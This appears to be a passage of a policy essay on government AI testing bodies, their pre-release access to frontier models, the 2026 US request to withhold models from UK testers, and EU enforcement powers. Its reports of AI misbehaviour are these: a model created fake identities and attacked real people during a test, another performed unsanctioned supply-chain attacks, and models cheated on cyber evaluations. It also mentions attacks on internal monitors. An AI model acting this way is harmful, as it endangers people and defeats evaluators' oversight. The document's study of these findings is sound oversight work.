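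Access improved later that year, when the two institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But it remained uneven, and Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK institute only after releasing it in 2025. The public could rarely tell how uneven access was. In January 2026, the minister refused to give a running commentary, according to Parallel Parliament, so it remained unclear whether other developers had withheld models.

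### How Washington gained a say over new models

Until the summer of 2026, American companies mostly decided for themselves who got early access to powerful models. Anthropic gave the first Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, to a small group of partners through Project Glasswing. OpenAI had a similar program called Daybreak.

The US government first intervened openly in June, when it imposed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the restrictions essentially banned foreign users from both models. The Commerce Department was worried that users could get round the models' safeguards, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The government later lifted the restrictions, but foreign customers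 had seen how suddenly they could lose access to a model.

Executive Order 14409, also from June, invited developers to let American officials see a new model before their other partners did.

In July CNBC reported that the Trump administration had gone further and was dictating which companies and organisations could use the newest models. The story, reprinted in ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter and also said that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. Constantin connects the change to a government programme called Gold Eagle and notes that the White House describes participation as voluntary (*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier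 AI*, 2026).

The two accounts can be reconciled. A company may be legally free to ignore a government's request, but Anthropic would have had good reason to comply because the same government had just barred foreign users from its models.

### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The model is meant for cybersecurity and the life sciences and has relaxed safeguards, so only approved organisations can use it. In its announcement, Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to include more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible.

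The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not submitted the model to the UK institute before launch, although it had given access to similar American bodies. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, and Kelly reports fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among US developers. The Cabinet Office's public response, as Jones quotes it, said the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but did not mention the model.

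Anthropic gave no reason for excluding the institute and did not link the decision to the institute's findings about Mythos 5, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). The institute had disclosed in August that, during a test in July, Mythos 5 created fake identities and tried to attack real people outside the exercise. Anthropic excluded every foreign organisation, so revenge for that disclosure, which some people may have suspected, doesn't fit the facts very well. The company's reference to working with the US government points to a different explanation, though we can't tell from it who first proposed the restriction.

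OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Mythos 5.1, and the UK institute had tested Astra before its release. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability "critical", the highest level in its framework, so the danger of the model alone cannot explain why British testers had access to Astra but not to Mythos 5.1.

### The White House request

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Sean Cairncross, who heads that office, is one of the two officials the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited to manage the US centre.

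A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The British test of Astra three weeks earlier seems inconsistent with that claim, unless US agencies had already finished with Astra or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

The White House asked for a delay, but for a body that tests models before release, a delay until launch day has much the same effect as a refusal. The testers can still examine the public product, but they have no early view of the model to compare with the company's account of its own assessment.

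It is less certain which models the request affected. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links it to the three released on 22 September and says Opus 5.5 was the second model that Anthropic had declined to submit that month. The Reuters report, carried by Deccan Chronicle as *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), refers only to "new models". The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

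The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. The institute had tested Astra, and it published a report on the results on 28 September.

### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. According to Butcher's summary of the story in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately, and the UK institute would again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

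Narayan confirmed the outcome to Bloomberg the next day. The minister said the UK had worked closely with the US to keep its access and was "very confident" of being able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Narayan also gave some credit to a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles, which had brought ministers and technology executives together.

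Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days. Neither figure is exact, because nobody has published when the White House made or withdrew its request.

Much of this episode reached the public through unnamed officials, and some details are much better supported than others.

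| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The UK institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before its launch | De Zoete acknowledged the lack of access. Anthropic's announcement limited the model to US organisations |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back | Politico's two unnamed sources, and an unnamed British official who confirmed the story to Bloomberg |
| The purpose was to secure American systems first | One unnamed US official |
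| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | An inference. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed, and Butcher states it as fact |
| Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld the models of 22 September | Kelly's reading of the Politico story, without confirmation from either company |
| Washington reversed the request | The Telegraph's report. Narayan confirmed on the record that access would continue |

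The fourth claim matters most for assigning responsibility. The launch came more than three weeks before Politico's story, so the request could have caused Anthropic's decision only if the White House made it well before it became public. That is possible, since the official called it a standing policy. Or Anthropic may have acted out of its own caution after the export restrictions, and the White House may have later asked OpenAI to do the same.

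### Access since October

The institute's recent publications suggest that both companies are cooperating again. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, describes how staff tested OpenAI's newest model on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The model's cyber safeguards were disabled for the tests, which normally requires the developer's help. This is good evidence of cooperation, but OpenAI released the model in November, so a December report doesn't prove that the testers had it before launch.

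The evidence is better for Anthropic. In December the institute reported findings from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic seems to have given British testers the successor to the model it had withheld.

A report from 23 October covers Mythos 5, which the institute had been testing in July, before the dispute began. The report is therefore not a sign that access was restored.

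### A company's refusal and a government's request

The immediate effect on the UK institute is the same whether a company or its government holds back a model, but the two cases differ in who is responsible and what the British government can do.

When a company refuses access by its own choice, the decision covers only its own models, and critics know whom to blame. In 2024, British MPs wanted to name such companies, presumably hoping that embarrassment would change their minds. The government can also argue that testing is in the company's interest.

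A request from the White House can cover every American developer at once, including the makers of the strongest models. British officials then have to bargain with another government, as Narayan did, and early access becomes one more issue between the two countries, alongside trade, intelligence and a disagreement about AI regulation. Butcher expected the two governments to clash over regulation as soon as they had settled access.

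Under the Seoul commitments, the US government, as the home government, can nominate the UK institute to test a company's models, but it does not have to. A developer that withholds a model from the institute at its own government's request has probably not broken the pledge, provided it assesses the model itself before deployment.

The request did not clearly contradict the chair's statement at Bletchley either, because the statement left each government to focus on models from its own country. It also said governments were expected to share results. If US agencies had sent their findings to London, British officials would have lost less, though they would have had to trust tests they could not repeat.

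Delayed access would also prevent the UK institute from providing a second opinion before release. While it waits, the only government testers who can see an unreleased American model work for a government that wants American companies to win. The American testers may be just as rigorous, but if they missed a problem, or their superiors preferred not to disclose one, no other government could find it before the release.

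### Does dependence on access weaken a monitor?

The UK's AI Security Institute is well funded compared with similar bodies. It tells potential recruits that it has £66 million a year, priority use of large public computers, and pre-deployment access to leading models. It can count on the money and computers for as long as British ministers agree, but its access to models depends on developers, nearly all of them American, and since 2026 also on the White House.

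Because a developer can withhold access, the institute has a reason to be careful about what it publishes. Suppose its staff learn, while testing a model, that the developer skipped an assessment it had promised to make. If they publish this, the developer can withhold its next model without explaining why. The institute would then have made one breach public but lost the chance to examine later models. Its staff might reasonably decide to raise the matter in private instead.

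A second reason to stay quiet is that accusing an American company could annoy a White House that dislikes foreign oversight, just after British ministers have spent political effort on restoring access. Officials could hold back a report because they expect trouble, even if nobody has threatened them, and outsiders would see only that no report had appeared.

However, the institute's conduct during the dispute counts against the simplest version of this argument. Four days after Politico's story, when it could not be sure of early access to another American model, the institute published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A supply-chain attack reaches its victims by tampering with software or services they rely on. In simulated cyber evaluations, with the filters that normally block such behaviour switched off, Astra carried out these attacks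 without authorisation, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The result was embarrassing for OpenAI, the only one of the two companies that had just let British testers in, but OpenAI still went on to help them test GPT-6.2 Astra.

The institute also published critical findings about Anthropic. Less than two weeks after the reversal, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported on a simulated recreation of the July incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' models, which may have made the findings less damaging to Anthropic, but they named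 Mythos 5 as a particularly clear case.

According to Butcher, the British minister Narayan planned to say in the speech of 12 October that AI companies must strengthen their security and cannot be left to regulate themselves. The Telegraph had reported on 11 October that access had been restored.

The institute is clearly willing to publish bad news about a model. It has not published any about a company's promises, so it is harder to say whether it would. Officials have been more reserved on that subject. The technology department did not answer Computer Weekly in 2024, Narayan would not say in January 2026 which companies had shared their models, and the Cabinet Office responded to the Mythos 5.1 story by praising its collaboration with Anthropic. This reserve could be because the government depends on the companies' goodwill, or because it treats commercial information cautiously and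 has never asked its institute to check pledges, and the record doesn't show which.

Companies also have reasons to stay on good terms with the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, which a developer would much rather hear about from a friendly government than from an attacker. Developers also benefit from being able to tell customers that a government has tested a model. These benefits probably explain why access has been so durable. Anthropic seems to have left the institute out of a major release only once in the three years since Bletchley, and it resumed cooperation within weeks.

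The benefits of testing give companies a reason to keep inviting testers, but they offer less protection to an institute that monitors pledges. A company that learns of a security flaw can fix it and ship a better product, whereas a finding that it has broken its own safety framework brings an embarrassing headline and possibly a lawsuit. Companies might even prefer testers who don't check the pledges. They also have more testers to choose from than they did in 2024, including the US centre and the private evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, it could still get outside opinions from American organisations.

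The benefits of testing to a company matter little when its government makes the decision. OpenAI let the UK institute test Astra at the start of September and presumably saw some value in it, but a few weeks later the White House asked the company to stop letting the institute test new models. The institute's dependence on Washington now looks more serious than its dependence on companies, because being useful to American companies does little to earn an American administration's goodwill.

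The US centre also depends on developers for access, since its agreements are voluntary too. The White House is less of a threat to that access, because the administration wants American agencies to see models first. But the administration can also replace the centre's managers or change its tasks, and has done both. A finding that displeased the White House would put the people who made it at risk, even if the centre kept receiving models.

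Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, conclude that the UK institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted. They suggest that it do more work that doesn't depend on developers sharing unreleased models, such as researching ways to verify claims about AI systems and helping British companies that evaluate AI. Ministers would have to widen the institute's remit before it could help those companies. If the institute relied less on early access, it could be more blunt about models that developers have already released. But it would know less about when companies assess their models and what they find, which is most of what a monitor of the Seoul commitments needs to know. It could have both independence and early access only if Parliament gave it a legal right to the models, and even then the law might be hard to enforce against an American company whose government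 had told it to delay sharing them.

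## Can the institutes say in public that a pledge was broken?

Neither institute seems to have said publicly that a company broke a summit pledge. The UK institute names American models and publishes unflattering findings about them, but ministers decide how much to tell the public about which models developers have shared. The US centre's 2026 reports on individual models all seem to be about Chinese ones. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told the centre to pause public reports on its reviews.

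### What people do with a published finding

Legislators, journalists, customers and investors can press a company only about what they know. That information is the part of Dai's mechanism that a testing body could supply.

In spring 2026 the UK institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, as the law firm Wiggin quotes it. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders dated 15 April, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned that AI models were learning to do work that had once required rare criminal expertise. They used the institute's finding to explain to these leaders, most of whom would never have read a technical evaluation, why companies should improve their defences.

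When the institute publishes nothing, politicians have to rely on leaks. In September, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the model that Anthropic had withheld from the institute. Davey was relying on a Financial Times story, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In the reply quoted by AJ Bell, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help keep people safe, but did not explain what had happened to the model.

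The closest anyone has come to checking a company against its own framework with an outside evaluator's report relied on the private evaluator METR, not on either institute. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches it when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR then published its own study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the study with the framework and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

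Cotra works at METR but did not work on the study and saw only the redacted version, so any careful reader could have made the same comparison. Crossing a threshold determines which promises apply, though it doesn't in itself break one. A prospective investor would want to know that the company and an informed reader disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed.

### What the UK institute publishes

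The AI Security Institute is fairly frank about models in its posts. Besides the critical reports on GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5, it published a finding in July 2026 that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Another post from that month describes how staff attacked frontier companies' internal monitors, which are meant to catch a company's own models misbehaving. The institute also disclosed the incident in which AI agents acted against real people during one of its tests, which was at least as embarrassing for the institute as for any developer.

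Judging by their titles, none of the papers on the list assesses whether a company kept its commitments. A reader can learn that a safeguard is weak, but not whether the developer had promised a stronger one.

The institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, is less useful for this purpose. It uses two years of evaluations to describe how AI has been developing. The institute's short summary of the report names no model or developer, though its summaries of individual tests often do. Industry-wide trends can help a minister plan, but a customer can't learn from them which company released a model without assessing it, even if every point on a chart is labelled with a name.

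The government is much less open about access. In a written answer in January 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan refused to say whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had shared their latest models with the institute before release. The answer, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, adds that the institute "aims to publish results" where commercial and security sensitivities allow.

Five months later, on 16 June, another minister volunteered the same kind of information, telling the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to the debate record in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). The minister was defending the government's record on AI security, and early access to two of Anthropic's best-known models reflected well on the government.

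It is hard to find a rule that would produce both answers. What the public knows about the institute's access has come out piecemeal, from whoever had a reason to mention it:

| Model | Did the UK institute have it before release? | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No, only afterwards | A Google spokesperson told TIME, about five months after the release |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes, in a pre-release version | The institute published its alignment tests |
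| Mythos and Fable | Yes | A minister told the House of Lords |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | No | The Financial Times reported it, and the institute's director later acknowledged it |

Peter Kyle, who was technology secretary when the institute changed its name, promised in a letter about the institute to keep both Houses of Parliament updated on its work as it progressed. That promise doesn't mention access to particular models, so an update could satisfy it while leaving out every model the institute couldn't get access to.

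### The letter to the prime minister

The AI Security Institute's most direct public warning is a letter from its two directors to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, dated 29 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of it the next day to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister.

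One of those MPs published the transcript. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces passages in which the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, AI's "capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes another passage, in which they found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

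These passages describe a danger and don't ask for anything. The requests made that day came from Burnham, who called for international agreement on four principles, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
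- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham told the committee that these experts might work inside the companies.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

The second and third principles are very similar to the last two Seoul commitments, on transparency and outside assessment. Burnham presented these principles as the start of a conversation and did not mention, in the quoted remarks, that many of the companies concerned had already made similar promises.

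The letter is good evidence that the institute's leaders can publicly criticise the state of the whole industry, but weaker evidence that they could criticise one company, because the quoted passages name no developer. The warning also suited the prime minister, Burnham, who wanted AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency and asked the institute to publish it. A letter accusing Anthropic or Google of breaking a pledge would presumably need a minister's consent too. Burnham had spoken to the chief executive of Anthropic and the chair of Google DeepMind two days before the hearing, and might not have welcomed such a letter that weekend.

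Byrne then told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's published report, which may have been the METR study that Cotra used. Such redactions would be a problem for any evaluator. Byrne asked whether the companies would really go along with the four principles. Burnham replied that some people in the industry were worried themselves and wanted governments to intervene.

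### What Washington stopped the centre from publishing

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had directed the US centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. The story began with this article, Amrith Ramkumar's "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow". Senator Budd's office (2026) cites it in a letter about the centre, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises it.

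The restriction therefore applied to publishing reviews, and the sources described it as temporary. Testing continued, since five American companies had submitted models to the centre by that month. Some publishing continued too. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2 (a Chinese model released on 16 June), followed by the joint British and American report on Kimi K3 from July and an entry on GLM-5.3 (released by Z.ai on 14 August). Either the pause ended within a few weeks or it never applied to Chinese models.

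The pause's effect on reports about American models is harder to judge, because the centre had already published little about its partners' models for more than a year before it was reportedly told to stop. It had completed dozens of evaluations by then, but the pre-release evaluations of American models on its list date from 2024.

The administration is more open about who takes part. The Commerce Department named the three companies that signed testing agreements in May 2026, Axios reported that day, while the British minister would not say in January whether xAI, one of the three, had shared its latest model. But the agreements are only plans to test, and the department did not announce which models it received under them or when.

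Some findings may reach the federal government, an important customer, without becoming public. The centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to help evaluate AI systems during procurement. A purchasing official who knows that a model failed a test can decline to buy it, but private customers and smaller governments would not know the reason for that decision.

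### A testing framework nobody outside can read

A White House official said the government had completed the executive order's voluntary framework for testing new models' hacking abilities by the August deadline and was discussing the next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had not yet published the framework. There is no clear sign that it has done so since.

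There are reasons to keep part of it secret. The order classifies the process for measuring cyber capabilities, and a company that knew the exact tests could train a model to do well on them. But outsiders need the terms a developer agrees to when it joins, not the test questions. They need to know, for example, how early the developer hands over a model and whether it must wait for an answer before releasing it. Without those terms, outsiders can't check a company's claim that it follows the federal framework.

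The framework is separate from the summit pledges, so a company could ignore it and still keep its Seoul commitments. It adds a second set of voluntary promises with the same defect, and unlike the Seoul commitments, the public can't read them.

### Why Chinese models get more public scrutiny

The institutes can publish findings about open-weight models without an agreement with the developer. The US centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. In July, the UK institute reported that the cyber abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

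A Chinese developer that plans to publish its next model's weights also can't punish the testers by withholding the model. American politicians like the results. Senator Budd's office praised the centre for its leading role in publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones, and for publishing research on security vulnerabilities. The work is also clearly within the centre's mandate.

Most signatories of the Seoul commitments are American, but the US government publishes least about their models. The centre gives a lot of attention to DeepSeek, which never signed the commitments.

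Z.ai signed the pledge but still had no published safety framework in 2026. The centre could point this out the next time it reports on one of Z.ai's GLM models. Doing so would require no confidential evidence and risk no company's cooperation, so this is probably the easiest broken pledge for either institute to announce. But readers abroad might discount the finding if a US agency with a duty to promote American interests accused a Chinese company and said nothing about American ones. The UK institute would be more believable, particularly if it listed all the signatories without a framework, wherever they were based.

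American models do appear in the reports on Chinese ones, for comparison. The joint report on Kimi K3 gave scores for leading American models with their safeguards switched off. So the centre and its partners can sometimes agree to publish results for American models, at least when those models outperform the Chinese ones.

### How much secrecy do the tests need?

The security argument for confidentiality is the easiest to accept, because a report explaining how to get round a model's safeguards would help attackers until the company fixed the weakness. Software researchers usually handle this by telling the manufacturer first and publishing later. The UK institute has studied with the National Cyber Security Centre how far that practice could work for AI safeguards, and in February 2026 the institute published an automated technique for breaking the best-defended systems. Delaying publication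 is therefore often enough, and disclosing only that a test took place gives attackers almost no help.

Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Rivals would like to know what an unreleased model can do and when it will come out, and a developer would be foolish to share internal documents with a tester who might publish them. Much of this information loses its value at launch, when customers can use the model and the company publicizes its test scores. Details of how the company built the model stay sensitive for longer, but a monitor could report a missing safety assessment without revealing them.

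The harder problem is keeping developers candid. Voluntary testing produced its best results when developers shared sensitive internal material with the institutes. If an institute began using that material to accuse developers in public, company lawyers would probably limit what engineers could share. Testers might then find fewer flaws, and models could end up less safe even though the public had more reports about them.

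Two points weaken that argument a little. First, the tests give developers something they can't easily get elsewhere. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that companies could not carry out evaluations tied to national security and public safety on their own, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Second, secrecy may not preserve cooperation for long. The think tank CNAS (2025) argued in a report on the US government's readiness for AI that voluntary information sharing already faced hurdles and would probably not be enough as companies came to have more to lose from transparency.

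Pressure for disclosure grew in the summer of 2026, after a security incident during an OpenAI model evaluation that involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. ARI (2026), an American campaign for AI safeguards, published a July letter from AI leaders calling for clear federal rules requiring transparency about companies' internal capabilities, tests and incidents. In Britain, a Commons committee asked the government, in a letter published by UK Parliament, how confident it was that developers' pre-deployment evaluations were robust enough, and whether their voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The institute's staff are probably best placed within government to answer both questions. But MPs had to put them to the government, and Narayan's reply in January had been incomplete.

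The arguments for secrecy do little to justify that refusal. Companies had already released the models, and the only question was whether the institute had received them beforehand. A yes or no would have revealed no flaw or design secret. It might have embarrassed a company that had not shared its model, which could have put later access at risk. That risk is real, but it is diplomatic, and the minister's phrase "commercial and security sensitivities" doesn't describe it very well.

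### Publishing the fact of a test

The government could keep sensitive findings private and still publish a register of tests. MPs asked for most of its contents in 2024. For each frontier model that a Seoul signatory releases, the register would give:

- the date of release, and the date on which the institute received the model, if it did;
- how many days the testers had, and whether they saw the final version;
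- which risks they tested for, and whether they could switch off safeguards or read the model's reasoning;
- whether they recommended changes, and whether the developer made all, some or none of them;
- a short reply from the developer, if it wants to give one.

The register has to include models the institute never received. Otherwise a company could avoid a bad entry by sharing nothing. The length of the test also matters, because a developer could hand over a model the afternoon before launch and advertise that the government had tested it.

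An entry of this kind would have settled part of the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro within weeks. Journalists would have seen that the UK institute received the model only after its release, and the legislators who signed the letter to Google would have known what to ask. The entry would also be direct evidence of whether the commitment to explain outsiders' role in assessing a model was kept.

Recording whether a developer followed advice is more delicate. A company may reject a recommendation for good reasons, such as having found a better fix, so an entry of "none" would sometimes make its response look worse than it was. The institute might also soften its advice to avoid publishing a series of refusals. The developer's reply helps with the first problem. For the second, the institute could keep a private record of its advice and let a parliamentary committee inspect it later.

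Even a complete register would not show whether the company had assessed the risks itself before release, which is the promise that matters most. The institute could ask to see the dated assessment and publish only whether the company had provided it. The institute would then not be accusing anyone of a breach or exposing trade secrets, but a company that repeatedly refused would have to explain its refusals to customers and investors.

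Ministers could start most of this without a new law, provided the agreements with developers allow it or the government renegotiates them. They would do best to set the publication dates in advance. An official who must publish the register every three months doesn't have to choose when to report a missing model, even during a dispute with Anthropic or the White House.

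## What can bodies with legal powers do that these two cannot?

A body with legal powers can demand a company's safety records and punish it for refusing. The European Union's AI Office has been able to demand records since August 2026. The European Commission, which includes the office, can fine a company that refuses and, in an extreme case, order it to take a model off the European market. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, and New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. South Korea can order companies to correct violations, but its fines are very small.

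These laws don't enforce the Seoul commitments as such. They do require much of what the companies promised there.

### The AI Office's powers

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. National governments gave final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened, so its drafters could not have built on the commitments. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, have applied since August 2025. The strictest of these cover the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers that their developers must address, including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control.

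Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, although companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Unlike under the Seoul commitments, a company's home government therefore has no special role.

The power to demand records matters most for checking a promise. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to hand over the documents the Act obliges it to keep, plus any other information the Commission needs to judge whether the company complies. This could include dated risk assessments and release decisions, which neither the UK institute nor the US centre can demand.

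The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to request access through an API (the connection that other software uses to reach a model) or by other means, including the source code. The AI Office must first consult a board of national representatives. It can then evaluate the model only if the company's documents were not enough to judge compliance or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, so this is not a routine test before each launch.

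It is also unclear how early the AI Office could see a model. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 92 does not mention unreleased models. A company that has never offered a particular model in the EU might argue that the office has no right to ask for it.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, if the European Commission finds a problem with a model, it can ask the company to comply with its obligations, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company under scrutiny can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to competition cases, which companies often settle by promising to change their behaviour.

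Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the rules, withholding or falsifying information, denying access to a model and ignoring a measure the Commission requested. The Commission must hear the company before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

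### The Code of Practice

The AI Act describes the duties for the most advanced models in general terms. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which companies can choose to sign, supplies more detail. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns many of the Seoul promises into specific tasks. Yoshua Bengio, who had said in 2024 that regulation would have to accompany the Seoul commitments, chaired one of the groups that drafted it.

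| Promise in Seoul | Equivalent in the Code |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Give the AI Office the full framework within five business days of approving it. Publish a summary if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Define measurable tiers for the main risks, including at least one that the model has not reached |
| Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep it below the threshold | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable with a safety margin, and report how the company made the decision |
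| Adhere to the framework | Review adherence at least once a year, recording any departures and the reasons for them |
| Explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" | Use independent evaluators, with two exceptions, and describe the access they had |

The Code defines "appropriate", a word that greatly weakened the Seoul text, as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A company could still dispute whether a step is necessary, but it could not justify skipping one just because it was inconvenient.

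The most useful document for a monitor is the report that a company must give the AI Office by the time it releases a model. The company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, how it decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It must also include all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that officials don't see only examples the company selected. The company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report straight away.

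The Code allows companies to redact information from these reports where a national security law requires it. A request like the one the White House made about the UK institute in September 2026 would not be enough, because the exception covers only legal requirements. But Congress could pass a law requiring American companies to leave information out.

Another gap is that a company can do without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or if it looked early enough and could not find anyone qualified. In its report, it must justify using either exception. After release, it must also give independent researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It cannot retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

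CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. Much of the improvement would come from requiring companies to write down what they decided and why, which even a company with excellent tests might not do voluntarily.

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet the legal duties behind it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories can show they comply with the Act by adhering to the Code. A company that breaks a promise in the Code is not automatically fined, but it loses its easiest way of showing compliance, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Adherence isn't conclusive proof of compliance either, so the AI Office can still question a company that has followed the Code in full.

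The Commission's list has 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which has signed only the safety chapter. By my count, nine of the twenty companies that accepted the Seoul commitments are on the list: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it restricted innovation, but still has to obey the Act, Euronews (2025) reported. Z.ai and the other Chinese developers that signed in Seoul have not signed the Code either.

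According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means. Christoph adds that they can expect more requests for information. This gives the EU some leverage over companies that would rather not make promises but want European customers.

### What the EU has enforced so far

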